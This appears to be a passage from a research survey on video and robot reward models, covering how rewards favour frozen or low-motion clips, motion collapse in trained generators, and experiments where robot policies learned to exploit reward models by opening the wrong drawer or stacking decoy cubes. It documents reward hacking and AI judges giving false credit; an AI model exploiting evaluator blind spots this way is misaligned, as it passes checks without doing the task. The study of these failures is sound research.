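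The motion-quality head's result on VE-Bench is hard to reconcile with *IsoVRBench*. The head scored the original above the stuttering copy for only 11% of hold-2 clips on VE-Bench, compared with 71.6% of pairs in *IsoVRBench*. The severity of the change cannot explain the difference, because the head also scored most frozen clips above the originals on VE-Bench. Its response to lost motion may depend on the type of video, which was newly generated in *IsoVRBench* and edited in VE-Bench.

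Claude Opus 4.8, a general model used as a judge, missed fewer kinds of motion loss. It clearly penalized completely frozen clips but not the milder hold-2 and hold-4 versions. On a scale from 1 to 7, its average scores were 5.29 for original edits, 5.38 for hold-2 clips, 5.29 for hold-4 clips and 3.71 for frozen clips.

Twenty-five human raters cast 500 votes on 100 pairs, choosing the video that better carried out the instruction. They preferred the original to hold-2 in 96% of votes and to hold-4 in 98%. VideoReward's motion-quality head agreed with the majority on only 20% of the hold-2 pairs and 10% of the hold-4 pairs.

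A reward model's features may also lack the information needed to detect mild motion suppression. Li, Gao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of their Qwen3-VL-32B base reward model. It separated originals from frozen clips with 96.2% accuracy, but from hold-2 clips with only 52.9%. A more complex classifier might still find traces of mild suppression in these features. In Luan and colleagues' work on speed, by contrast, a similar classifier found information that the model did not use in its answers.

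### Why a still clip scores well

A typical consistency term averages the similarity of neighbouring frames:

C = (1/(T − 1)) · [sim(x₁, x₂) + sim(x₂, x₃) + … + sim(x_T₋₁, x_T)].

Its designers want to penalize flicker and objects that change shape between frames. But ordinary movement also makes neighbouring frames differ, and C reaches its maximum of 1 when all the frames are identical.

Warping error is meant to allow for movement. It estimates how each part of the picture moves between two frames, shifts the pixels accordingly and measures the remaining mismatch. Even real videos have some mismatch, because lighting changes and cameras add noise. A still clip has no movement to estimate wrongly, so its error is almost zero. *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that directly minimizing a related error made generated motion blurry and static.

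The hold-2 results show why partly suppressing motion also improves the score. Half of the steps between frames contain no change, while the other half cover about twice the usual distance. If warping error grew in proportion to distance, the average would stay at 33.2. It fell to 23.4, so a step of double length produces only about 1.4 times the error of a normal one. Fewer, larger jumps therefore score better than smooth movement over the same distance.

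A consistency term usually gives a shuffled clip a lower score than the original, because shuffling makes neighbouring frames less alike. A model that ignored frame order would give both clips the same score. A consistency term could therefore do well on Temporal Shuffle while failing completely on the motion ladder. It still cannot distinguish opening a drawer from closing it, because reversing a clip keeps the same frames next to each other.

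A reward that averages the scores of single frames can also favour stillness. The average cannot exceed the score of the best frame, so replacing every frame of a clip with its best one never lowers the reward. Freezing an arbitrary frame may lower it, but an optimizer can search for a good one. Movement also makes it harder to keep every frame sharp and free of distortions.

### Motion collapse in trained generators

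Li, Gao and colleagues then tested whether optimization would find the weakness without being given frozen clips. They first kept the weights of an editor called UniVideo fixed and adjusted only the random noise from which it produces a clip. They spent 40 steps matching the clip's appearance to a reference edit, then 80 steps raising the composite reward with its appearance terms capped, so that only the temporal part could add reward. Motion fell by 55%, while CLIP-T, which measures how well the frames match the text, rose from 0.61 to 0.72.

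Because that procedure isolates the temporal term, it is better evidence of what the term rewards than of what ordinary training would do. The second experiment, which is closer to ordinary training, adjusted a small set of weights added to the editor by following the gradient of the reward through the last denoising step. Motion fell by 28% overall and by 61% on clips whose edits had genuine motion at the start, while CLIP-T, which measures prompt adherence, rose again. Anyone tracking only the reward and CLIP-T would have thought the editor was improving.

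The 61% is an average over very few clips. The alternative, a reward model with an added motion input, did better on every clip, so the reported significance test implies that there were six. It changed motion by only 1% on those clips. This is good evidence that the composite caused the loss, since the rest of the training was the same.

Such a control matters because generators can also lose motion without being trained on a reward. According to Ye and colleagues, models that animate a starting image often produce less motion after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, even as their frames become sharper.

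Other groups found the same problem in text-to-video generators, and they call it motion collapse or describe it as static output. In *GraftOOD*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained Wan2.1-1.3B, a small open generator, with HPSv3, a reward model that scores single images, and combined its scores across the frames. They measured movement with dynamic degree, a benchmark metric based on how many clips contain substantial motion. The table compares three training methods.

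| Training method | HPSv3 | Dynamic degree | Motion-quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.70 | 48.61 | −0.34 |
| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | 28.67 | −0.43 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 14.24 | 0.21 |
| FlowAWR | 8.10 | 4.86 | 0.47 |

Methods that raised the reward more produced videos with less movement. FlowAWR, whose derivation starts from the exponential tilt, removed nearly all of it. The last column shows the score from VideoReward's motion-quality head, which was not used in this training. That score was highest for the generator with the least motion, so using it as an independent check would have hidden the problem. When Fu and colleagues trained on that score instead, dynamic degree also fell.

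Meituan's *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) had already described a "static tendency" when HPSv3 was the only reward, giving examples but not measuring how often it occurred. The report also explains that comparing each frame with the caption can discourage change, because as a video's content changes, some frames match the caption less well and lower the average. For "a hand closes a drawer", the frames before the hand arrives would lose points. The LongCat team therefore used only the best-scoring 30% of frames for this part of the reward.

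The team's other remedy was to add rewards for motion and text alignment, which, according to the report, prevented any one reward from taking over. However, Fu and colleagues found that adding a reward for measured motion to HPSv3 slowed the loss of motion without stopping it. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) shows the opposite failure, in which too much weight on motion produces flicker or camera shake that counts as movement but isn't what the prompt asked for.

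The reward in Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, had no explicit term for consistency. It was a latent reward model, which scores the generator's compressed internal representation without first turning it into a video. They trained it on preference pairs, froze it, and optimized the same small Wan generator against it:

| Training step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
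|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

Dynamic degree fell from 49 moving clips to 20, out of 72 test videos. Subject consistency rose, as it would for nearly static clips.

Su and colleagues attribute the failure to "distributional escape", in which the generator's outputs moved into a region the reward model had not been trained on. The reward model kept scoring them highly as their quality fell. The average score for generated samples rose from 0.666 to 0.781, while real videos stayed near 0.55. The generated samples also became more alike.

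This explains why the scores stopped tracking quality, but not why the generator moved towards stillness. Another checkpoint trained on a fixed latent reward kept almost all its motion, but its imaging quality fell from 67.91 to 60.01. The run in the table also included supervised training on real videos, which may have contributed to the loss of motion. Reward rose between the selected checkpoints, but the training curve for this kind of run had no clear upward trend. The evidence for exploitation is therefore weaker here than in the editing study, where changing only the reward removed the effect.

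Testing at a single point in training can also mislead. In a variant that kept updating the reward model, dynamic degree rose above 83 and then fell below 20. A test at the peak would have suggested that training had increased motion in the videos.

### Low-motion bias in preference data

People preferred moving clips almost every time on the motion ladder, yet their preferences can still teach a model to favour stillness. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) trace this to how developers make pairs for annotation, usually by generating two clips from separate random noise. When one clip is clean but nearly static and the other has the requested movement along with distorted limbs or flicker, annotators often choose the clean one.

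Annotators who prefer the stiller clip may well be right about each pair, because current generators make more mistakes when they produce more movement. But across the whole dataset, stillness then predicts which clip is preferred. A reward model can learn to favor stillness instead of recognizing the mistakes, just as an action classifier can learn to recognize the room instead of the action. The motion ladder removes this connection, since its still versions have no advantage in picture quality.

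The bias can reach the generator without a reward model. Wu and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the generator directly on preference pairs, and saw a substantial drop in dynamic degree. They then made both clips in each pair from the same real video with noise added, so the two had similar motion. Training on these pairs preserved the generator's motion. This supports their explanation, because the change removed the link between stillness and preference while people still chose the better clip.

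When developers do train a reward model on such data, the usual method can enlarge a small bias because it widens the score gap between preferred and rejected clips without limiting the gaps among preferred ones. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoliReward* that clips with a shortcut feature can therefore receive unusually high scores, and that a generator then converges on them. Their experiments concern distorted bodies and implausible physics, so they do not show that stillness is such a feature. If it is, GRPO would reinforce it whenever a still clip scores well above the others in its group.

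### Where motion survived

Li, Gao and colleagues also used the biased reward for best-of-N selection, in which an editor makes several versions and the one with the highest reward is kept. They found no drift towards still clips comparable to the motion collapse seen in other uses of the reward. Selection is limited to what the editor already produces, and the candidates did not include anything like the artificially frozen clips. A larger or more varied set might contain some, so the result does not show that selection is safe in general.

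The effect of fine-tuning also depended on the generator. The next table gives the change in motion for two generators. The UniVideo figures cover only the clips that had genuine motion at the start, and the CogVideoX-2b figures cover eight source videos.

| Reward used in training | UniVideo | CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore | −21% | −42% |
| Reward based on estimated motion between frames | −35% | −88% |

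On CogVideoX-2b, the composite increased measured motion by 19%, even though it had given a suppressed clip the top score in 97% of cases on VE-Bench. The other two rewards reduced motion more than they had on UniVideo. A reward's score for a frozen clip therefore does not determine whether training will reduce motion. The generator may be unable to move towards stillness, or another change may raise the reward more easily. Li, Gao and colleagues did not establish which explanation applied here. The increase is not necessarily an improvement, since flicker and camera shake can also raise measured motion.

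In another experiment, Li, He and colleagues used GRPO to train a 5-billion-parameter generator on VideoReward, giving text alignment twice the weight of either motion quality or visual quality. The generator's average score on VBench-2.0, a broad test of generated video, rose from 47.3 to 49.0. Its score for requested camera movements fell from 15.7 to 7.4, but its score for changes in object positions rose from 27.5 to 47.8. The extra weight on text alignment may have helped, because VideoReward's text-alignment head penalized suppressed motion on the ladder. Generators trained with reward models that had learned from the altered pairs did better overall.

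A composite reward can also give a still clip a low score if one of its parts checks the action. *EgoForge* (2026) describes a generator of first-person videos that lead to a given goal image. As a test, its developers made a clip that repeated the goal image throughout. The clip scored 0.82 for visual match with the goal but 0.21 for temporal causality, and its total of 0.44 was well below the median of 0.68 for generated videos. A generator trained on that reward would gain nothing by just displaying the goal. However, the test covered only one kind of prepared clip, and a clip with some movement towards the goal might score higher.

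## What robot reward models give credit for

Developers can test a robot reward model on recorded rollouts before training any policy on its scores. Such tests suit real robots because people can watch the recordings and label what happened, which replaces the ground-truth reward a simulator would supply.

### Separating success from the cues that accompany it

Liang and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind, RRM-Bench-1K, for their survey of robotic reward models. It has 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of robot, filmed by up to three cameras. All the failures happened naturally as the policies ran.

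In a successful rollout, the right movement, the right object and the right result appear together, so a model can score it well by tracking any one of them. The benchmark has four suites of videos in which these cues come apart:

- Action–Effect: the robot makes the right movement but nothing changes, as when it presses a switch that does not flip.
- Semantic/Ordered Constraint: the robot handles an object successfully but breaks the instruction, for example by putting it in the wrong place.
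- Persistence/Reversal: the robot achieves part of the task and later undoes it.
- Visibility: one camera shows the decisive moment of a rollout and another does not.

Annotators checked and timed the events in each video, and a program turned these events into a reference score that rises and falls with the state of the task. The main test samples the reference score once per second and, whenever it changes, checks whether the reward model's score moves in the same direction. Of the 17,381 changes, only 1,702 are falls. A model that always predicted a rise would be right nine times out of ten, so accuracy on the falls is more informative than overall accuracy.

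Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators. They either sent the general-purpose models the whole video in order and asked for a completion score for each frame, or sent them two neighbouring frames and asked whether the later one was closer to the goal. The table gives results for some of the leading models, along with Robometer and RoboReward. Precision is the share of predicted falls that were real, and recall is the share of real falls that the model predicted.

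| Model and input | Precision | Recall | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 74% | 24% | 0.366 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 70% | 24% | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pairs of frames | 33% | 36% | 0.340 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, pairs of frames | 29% | 38% | 0.329 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (4B), several cameras | 22% | 57% | 0.316 |
| VLAC-Cut | 28% | 27% | 0.272 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 17% | 47% | 0.252 |
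| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (4B), one camera | 16% | 52% | 0.242 |
| Robometer | 18% | 26% | 0.214 |
| RoboReward | 21% | 4% | 0.072 |

The general-purpose models that saw the whole video rarely raised false alarms but missed three quarters of the falls. Robo-Dopamine caught more than half of them, but most of its alarms were false. Half of the specialised models that used a single camera had a lower average F1 score across rises and falls than they would have had by always predicting a rise.

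The recall figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. About half of the falls in the reference score come at the end of a failed attempt, when the score withdraws the temporary credit it gave while the robot was trying. A model that never gave that credit would miss the fall, although its score would be reasonable.

RoboReward's result also reflects a use it wasn't designed for. It grades finished rollouts from 1 to 5, but here it graded 16 progressively longer portions of each video. Five grades are too coarse to register most changes, and its output stayed the same through 73% of them.

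### A wrong placement looks like progress

How often models detected a fall depended heavily on its cause. Of the 1,702 falls, 704 followed a dropped object or a failed release, and 54 followed a placement at the wrong destination. Some models often predict falls regardless of what happens, so Liang and colleagues compared each model's recall after a particular cause with its overall rate of predicting falls.

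The general-purpose models' recall was 10 to 36 percentage points above that overall rate after a drop or failed release, but at most 4 points above it after a wrong placement. Given the whole video, they detected at most 6% of the wrong placements. In one rollout, the robot released a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full completion.

A dropped object looks like a setback in almost any task, but a wrong placement involves the same grasping, carrying and releasing as a right one and leaves a similar final arrangement. To recognise the mistake, a model has to compare the destination with the instruction. The destination is often visible in a single frame, so greater sensitivity to frame order would not necessarily help.

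Some specialised models did better. Robometer and the smaller version of VLAC, a model that judges changes between frames, both exceeded their usual rates by 19 points after wrong placements. But no specialised model detected more than half of the wrong placements.

A failed rollout can also end with too high a score. Liang and colleagues measured this on 34 failures from the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites. They counted a failure as false credit if its final score reached the median final score of completed rollouts of the same task.

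| Model | Failures receiving false credit |
|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% |
| Robometer | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% |
| TOPReward | 56% |
| VLAC-8B | 72% |

With 34 videos, each failure counts for about 3 points, so the first four models differ by only a few videos. The gap between them and the last three is much too large to come from a few videos. TOPReward's score is based on the probability that a general vision-language model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether the task is complete. On this benchmark, that probability is a poor indicator of whether the robot has succeeded.

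VLAC-Cut has the best falling F1 of the specialised single-camera models, yet it gave false credit to half of these failures, so detecting setbacks during a rollout is evidently a different skill from judging its result.

### Lost achievements and hidden evidence

In one rollout from the Persistence/Reversal suite, a robot putting books back on a shelf had completed part of the task when it swept a shelved book and the shelf itself off the table. Liang and colleagues plotted nine models' scores for this rollout. Five models' scores dropped almost to zero, but two specialised models, VLAC-Cut and PRIMO-R1, ended with higher scores than before the shelf fell.

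In 66 of the benchmark's falls, the robot had lost something it had already achieved. The 8-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 detected 68% of these falls, Robometer 55%, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none. Robometer detected only about a quarter of all falls, so it is much more sensitive to this kind than to others.

The Visibility suite tests whether a score depends on the relevant evidence being visible. In one successful rollout, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. The front camera shows every step, while the wrist camera faces the drawer front and misses the placement. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the rollout a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. A low score is a cautious response to missing evidence, but a developer cannot distinguish that 0.04 from the score of a robot that failed. None of the models, as tested,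 could report that a view was insufficient.

On 22 videos in which the camera showed nothing relevant to the task, six of the seven general-purpose models predicted progress for 55% to 99% of the changes when judging pairs of frames. The prompt allowed only two answers, closer to the goal or further from it, so this is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems. When the same models received the whole video and could repeat a score, their scores stayed almost constant.

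Additional cameras helped models that have a separate input for each view. All four versions of Robo-Dopamine improved on rollouts with three cameras. Part of the gain may come from using the model as intended, since the single-camera test fed the same picture to all three of the model's inputs.

### Why final scores still select good rollouts

These errors mattered less when a model only had to rank finished rollouts. In the 28 tasks where the recorded rollouts differed in how much the robot completed, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the most complete rollout the highest final score 85% of the time. Flora-Rewarder did so 75% of the time, and TOPReward 38%, slightly below the 44% expected from a random choice.

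Liang and colleagues also used each model's scores as a filter, keeping the top-scoring tenth of all rollouts. The share of kept rollouts that were fully complete was 100% with Robometer, 93% with RoboReward and 87% with GPT-6.1 Sol. It would be 47% with random selection.

RoboReward could filter this well despite missing almost every fall because filtering requires judging how a rollout ended, not when something went wrong. RoboReward's training labels also depend mainly on the final state. The fixed collection of rollouts made filtering easier too, because failures that look like success were a minority in it. Reinforcement learning can make such failures more common.

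### Disagreement with human judges

People care about how a robot does a task as well as whether it finishes. *Position*, by Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, compared three reward models with human judgements of rollouts from RoboArena, a project that evaluates robot policies at several sites. An evaluator had scored each rollout from 0 to 100. The reward models were Robo-Dopamine, GVL running on GPT-5, and ReWiND, which learns to estimate progress from successful demonstrations and uses altered copies of them in place of real failures.

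Agreement was measured as the share of rollout pairs, each from the same task, in which the reward model preferred the same rollout as a person. Guessing would give 0.5. Agreement was between 0.72 and 0.77 for picking up and placing objects, depending on the model. It fell to the low or mid 0.6s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and was between 0.52 and 0.62 for using tools, such as erasing a whiteboard.

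The models missed mistakes in two videos. In one, from the researchers' own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising. In the other, a robot pouring nuts from a cup spilled some outside the plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND also kept rising. Both robots moved steadily towards the end of the task, and the scores rose with that movement.

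The rankings are harder to interpret than the videos because Tian, Wu and Bajcsy ranked each rollout by the sum of its rewards over all frames. If each frame's reward is an estimate of progress, a long rollout can collect more reward than a short one of the same quality, and an accident near the end barely changes the total. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from summing the rewards. Averaging them can cause a similar problem by giving a high score to a robot that hovers near its goal. Summing cannot explain the rising scores in the two videos, because those scores were wrong frame by frame.

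*Position* argues that reward models misjudge behaviour because they learn from too few real failures. GVL's judgements did match people's more often after it received videos of failures as examples. Cameras miss information such as force and touch, but *Position* points out that people judged the same behaviour accurately without those signals.

### Damaging the order of successful videos

Natural failures differ from successes in many ways at once, so a more controlled test takes a successful recording and disrupts only its sequence. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this test to compare three rewards based on how predictable a video is. They used 16 expert videos from Bridge, a public robot dataset, and 16 from another real-robot setting.

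VIPER rewards frames that a video-prediction model, trained on expert videos, considers likely given the frames before them. Diffusion Reward is based on how certain a video-generating model is about what comes next. DiTaR, the researchers' own method, compresses short clips into a representation meant to keep changes that matter to the task and drop other visual variation. It then measures the error e with which a second model reconstructs that representation from a noisy copy, using the preceding frames and the instruction. The score exp(−e) is high when the error is low, and the reward is the change in this score over time:

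r(t) = exp(−eₜ) − exp(−eₜ₋₄).

The four kinds of damage were making the video drift backwards, looping a segment, shuffling chunks of frames and duplicating frames. All four leave the individual frames unchanged. The table shows the percentage change in reward, which should be negative.

| Reward and videos | Drifting backwards | Looping | Shuffling chunks | Duplicating frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
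| DiTaR, Bridge | −2.4 | −3.5 | −16.8 | −21.1 |
| DiTaR, other | −1.6 | −1.0 | −9.2 | −26.4 |
| VIPER, Bridge | −0.5 | −1.7 | −6.0 | +7.0 |
| VIPER, other | +0.6 | +0.7 | −11.8 | +5.3 |
| Diffusion Reward, Bridge | −1.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| Diffusion Reward, other | +7.0 | +7.4 | −2.5 | +6.8 |

DiTaR gave the damaged videos a lower reward in all eight cases, while VIPER and Diffusion Reward each gave them a higher reward in four. Both gave more reward to videos with duplicated frames, probably because a repeated frame is easy to predict. Consistency measures for generated video have the same weakness.

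DiTaR's reward fell most when chunks were shuffled, but this is not clear evidence that it follows the order of a task. Shuffling creates abrupt jumps, which a model that predicts the next moment can detect without relying on the correct order of steps. DiTaR's reward fell by only 1.0% to 3.5% for backward drift and loops, which more closely resemble a robot undoing its own work.

Li and colleagues also compared damage to the sequence with changes in appearance that leave the behaviour the same. The next table shows how much the reward changed on real-robot videos, regardless of direction.

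| Reward | Frames shuffled locally | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.2% | 60.8% |
| Diffusion Reward | 0.1% | 32.3% |
| VIPER | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| DiTaR | 3.2% | 4.2% |

A good reward would change with shuffling but not with the camera. ReWiND and Diffusion Reward did the reverse, as one would expect if they relied mostly on static cues. Shuffling larger chunks did affect ReWiND's reward, but inconsistently, lowering it by 15.9% on simulated videos and raising it by 19.1% on real ones.

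### Reading progress from elapsed time

A model can also make the opposite mistake, relying on a frame's position in the video and ignoring what the frame shows. In successful demonstrations, later frames usually show more progress. When the training targets depend only on a frame's position, as Robometer's do for successful demonstrations, a model can match them perfectly by counting frames. It would then produce the same rising progress curve for a video of an arm that never moved.

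General vision-language models can behave this way without any robot training. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) introduced GVL in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* after finding that models given frames in order tended to return steadily rising scores, often ignoring the task description and the quality of the rollout. They suggest that the models learn to rely on chronology because their training videos are always in order.

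The usual metric for progress models, value-order correlation (VOC), does not reveal the problem. It measures only whether scores rise over time in successful demonstrations, so a score that simply tracks elapsed time gets a perfect 1.000. Liang and colleagues included such a score in their benchmark, and it detected no falls.

Another analysis covered 131 rollouts in which progress was uneven or the task remained unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with the state of the task in most of these rollouts. This happened in 75% of the rollouts for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. However, the median difference between the two correlations was small, at most 0.05 for every model.

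Changing the instruction is a sharper test because the frames and their timing stay the same. In *ARS*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) made 500 simulated videos in which a robot picks up and places one of two objects. They scored each video twice, once with the correct instruction and once with one that named the other object. The robot never approaches the other object, so the second score should not rise. The table shows for how much of the video's duration each score rose.

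| Model | Correct instruction | Wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 98% | 76% |
| R²VLM | 79% | 82% |
| SOLE-R1 | 73% | 64% |
| TOPReward (Qwen3-VL-32B) | 72% | 62% |
| LRM | 16% | 11% |
| ARS | 91% | 8% |

Robometer's score rose for most of the video even when the robot was handling the wrong object. It still rose for 69% of the video when increases below 0.01 were left out. LRM looks better only because its score hardly changes under either instruction. ARS, the researchers' own system, prompts a general vision-language model to list the events in a video, check each one against the footage and then assign progress.

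Elapsed time is only one possible reason for the false rises. The videos also show competent picking and placing, so a model that rewarded this movement regardless of the object would produce the same rises.

### What shuffling the frames costs

In GVL, Ma and colleagues shuffle the frames to keep the model from using elapsed time as a shortcut, but they leave the first frame in place and identify it as the start. Without that starting frame, the model might be unable to tell whether a drawer is being opened or closed, since both orders are physically possible.

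Judging each frame largely by its appearance also risks marking the robot down when it has lost no progress. The task may look less complete than in the previous frame because the gripper briefly hides an object or the robot moves away to get a better grip.

Liang and colleagues ran the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GVL's shuffled prompt and with a prompt that presented the frames in order:

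| Measure | Shuffled (GVL) | In order |
|---|---|---|
| Real falls detected | 42% | 20% |
| Predicted falls that were real | 17% | 69% |
| Falling F1 | 0.240 | 0.305 |
| Agreement with final completion | 0.27 | 0.60 |

The last row is a rank correlation, which would be 1 if the final scores ranked each task's rollouts exactly by how much of the task the robot had completed. Shuffling more than doubled the share of falls that the model detected, which is expected if the chronological order of the frames had been keeping the scores high. But about five out of six alarms were false, and the final scores became much less reliable for telling which rollouts had succeeded. Scores that fluctuate with the appearance of each frame would produce this pattern.

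The prompts also differed in wording, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of frame order. The prompt with ordered frames warned the model that elapsed time does not mean the task is complete and that scores may fall. This warning may have reduced the shortcut without any shuffling.

Hu and colleagues compared a GVL-style shuffled prompt with ARS, which examines stretches of video in their original order, using Qwen3.6-27B for both. Under the wrong instruction, the score rose for only 10% of the video with the shuffled prompt and 8% with ARS. Under the correct instruction, however, the shuffled prompt's scores followed the robot's steady progress much less well, with a VOC of 0.64 compared with 0.995 for ARS.

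The shuffled prompt also separated correct from wrong instructions less clearly than ARS did. Its average final score under the correct instruction exceeded its average peak score under the wrong one by 0.35, compared with 0.90 for ARS. ARS can also zoom in, look ahead and revise its list of events, so its advantage cannot be attributed to frame order alone.

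## What robot policies learned from visual rewards

A reward model's mistakes on recorded videos do the most harm if a policy learns to exploit them. In CRITICHACK, Luo and colleagues trained robot policies against visual reward models and used the simulator's record to determine what the policies had learned. On a drawer-opening task, training raised the robot's success rate and its rate of opening the wrong drawer by about the same amount.

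### The drawer experiment

An attempt at the drawer task succeeded if the policy opened the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer started partly open, and opening it more than 20 mm further without completing the task counted as a wrong-object failure.

The robot ran a diffusion policy, which removes noise in steps as a video generator does but produces a short series of arm movements instead of a clip. The policy used two cameras, and a separate camera filmed the rollout for the reward model. PPO adjusted all 251.7 million weights of the denoising network over 40 rounds of 126 episodes. The reward models stayed frozen and had no access to the joint positions used to judge whether a rollout succeeded.

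As a control, Luo and colleagues repeated the training with the same initial policy, algorithm and number of episodes, but with a ground-truth reward based on how far the middle drawer was open at the end. They tested every trained policy from the same 512 random seeds. The initial policy, which had learned only from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of these rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

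| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, final success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with any of the three learned rewards increased both success and wrong-object failures, while training with the ground-truth reward increased success with little change in wrong-object failures. With Robometer's success probability as the reward, wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five runs. With the ground-truth reward, the change ranged from −0.4 to +4.1 points. The ranges also did not overlap in three further runs with each reward. KL divergence from the initial policy was about the same under both rewards, so heavier training does not explain the difference.

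The success rate also hides some unwanted behaviour, because a rollout counts as a success even if the robot opens both drawers. Across all eight Robometer runs, the success rate rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that increase came from rollouts in which the robot also opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm. The share of rollouts in which it opened the middle drawer without doing this rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 points under the ground-truth reward.

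Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different drawer layout and an initial policy already trained on both RoboReward and Robometer scores. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. When they compared rollouts from the same starting seeds before and after training, 302 had changed from other failures to successes and 189 from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 had changed from success to wrong-object failure, and 50 had changed the other way. Training therefore mostly turned failures in which the robot achieved little into either successes or wrong-object failures.

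This pattern matches the exponential tilt. The formula, applied to the first policy's initial rollouts, predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The actual increases, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2 points, so reweighting existing behaviour accounts for most of the change but not all.

### Why Robometer looked accurate

Robometer separated successes from failures well on the initial policy's rollouts, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of .850. AUROC, the usual measure of this separation, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives .5 and perfect separation gives 1.

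Against wrong-object failures alone, it was only .539, which is not clearly better than guessing. The overall figure hid this because most failures were of other kinds. If S is the set of successes, W the wrong-object failures, N the other failures and F all failures together, then

AUROC(S, F) = λ · AUROC(S, W) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(S, N),

where λ is the proportion of failures that involve the wrong object. The formula holds exactly because every comparison between a success and a failure involves either a wrong-object failure or another failure.

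The 512 initial rollouts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so λ is 72/424, or .17. The AUROC against other failures was .914. Substituting these values gives

.17 × .539 + .83 × .914 = .09 + .76 = .85.

The overall AUROC would still have been .76 if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, and .93 if Robometer had separated the two groups perfectly. The overall figure therefore depends mostly on whether the reward model detects failures in which the robot does little, which is the easier task.

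The second initial policy came closer to the worst case, with wrong-object failures usually scoring higher than successes. Across 20,992 rollouts collected before, during and after training, the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was .372, although the overall AUROC was .813. Of the 16 rollouts that Robometer scored highest, 13 were wrong-object failures.

Lee and colleagues reported evidence that a reward model's accuracy on recorded episodes predicts how useful it is for training. On three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy correlated at .83 with the success rate of policies trained on its scores. Their results on a real robot arm fit the same pattern. On a task of placing a toy monkey on a towel, training on RoboReward's grades raised success from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% for training on a person's verdicts. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model that was less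 accurate on their benchmark, raised it only to 10%.

CRITICHACK does not contradict this, because success rose there too. But a correlation with success doesn't show how the policy fails in the remaining attempts. A policy that fails half the time may be dropping the toy or carefully placing a different one on the towel, and its success rate would be the same either way.

### Stacking the wrong cube

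In Luo and colleagues' second task, the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it tended to choose a cube by its position.

Robometer's scores also depended on the stacked cube's starting position. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, stacking the cube from the second position scored higher than stacking the cube from the first, whether that cube was the target or the decoy. Stacks of the near-red decoy averaged .67 from the second position and .52 from the first.

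When the target was in the first position and the near-red decoy in the second, three training runs with Robometer's reward increased the share of rollouts that stacked the wrong object from 20% to 69%. Training with the ground-truth reward eliminated these errors. When the cubes swapped places, Robometer's reward favoured the target, and training with it also eliminated the errors. A flawed reward can therefore produce a good policy if the flaw happens to favour the right object, but fail when the objects are rearranged.

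A third version put the target back in the first position but used a blue decoy in half of the training episodes. Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube average scores of only .12 to .17. Since the policy largely chose the same position whatever the decoy's colour, these low scores led it to choose the first position in every episode. The policy stopped stacking the wrong cube even when the decoy was near-red, although Robometer still scored stacks of the near-red cube too highly. Success reached 84% or more in both this version and the one with the cubes swapped.

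The increase to 69% comes from a difficult case, in which the decoy's colour was 90% of the way from blue to the target's red. The drawer result is more worrying for ordinary use, because a person can easily tell the upper and middle drawers apart.

### Stronger optimization

Luo and colleagues also ran a more restricted form of training, which kept the policy's weights fixed and trained a small selector to choose among 24 starting noise sequences. The selector could quickly concentrate on the highest-scoring sequences. On the drawer task with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose in all five runs. In one run, these failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 rollouts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. Robometer's mean score rose from .30 to .79. A selector trained from the same start on the ground-truth reward succeeded in 54 of 64 rollouts.

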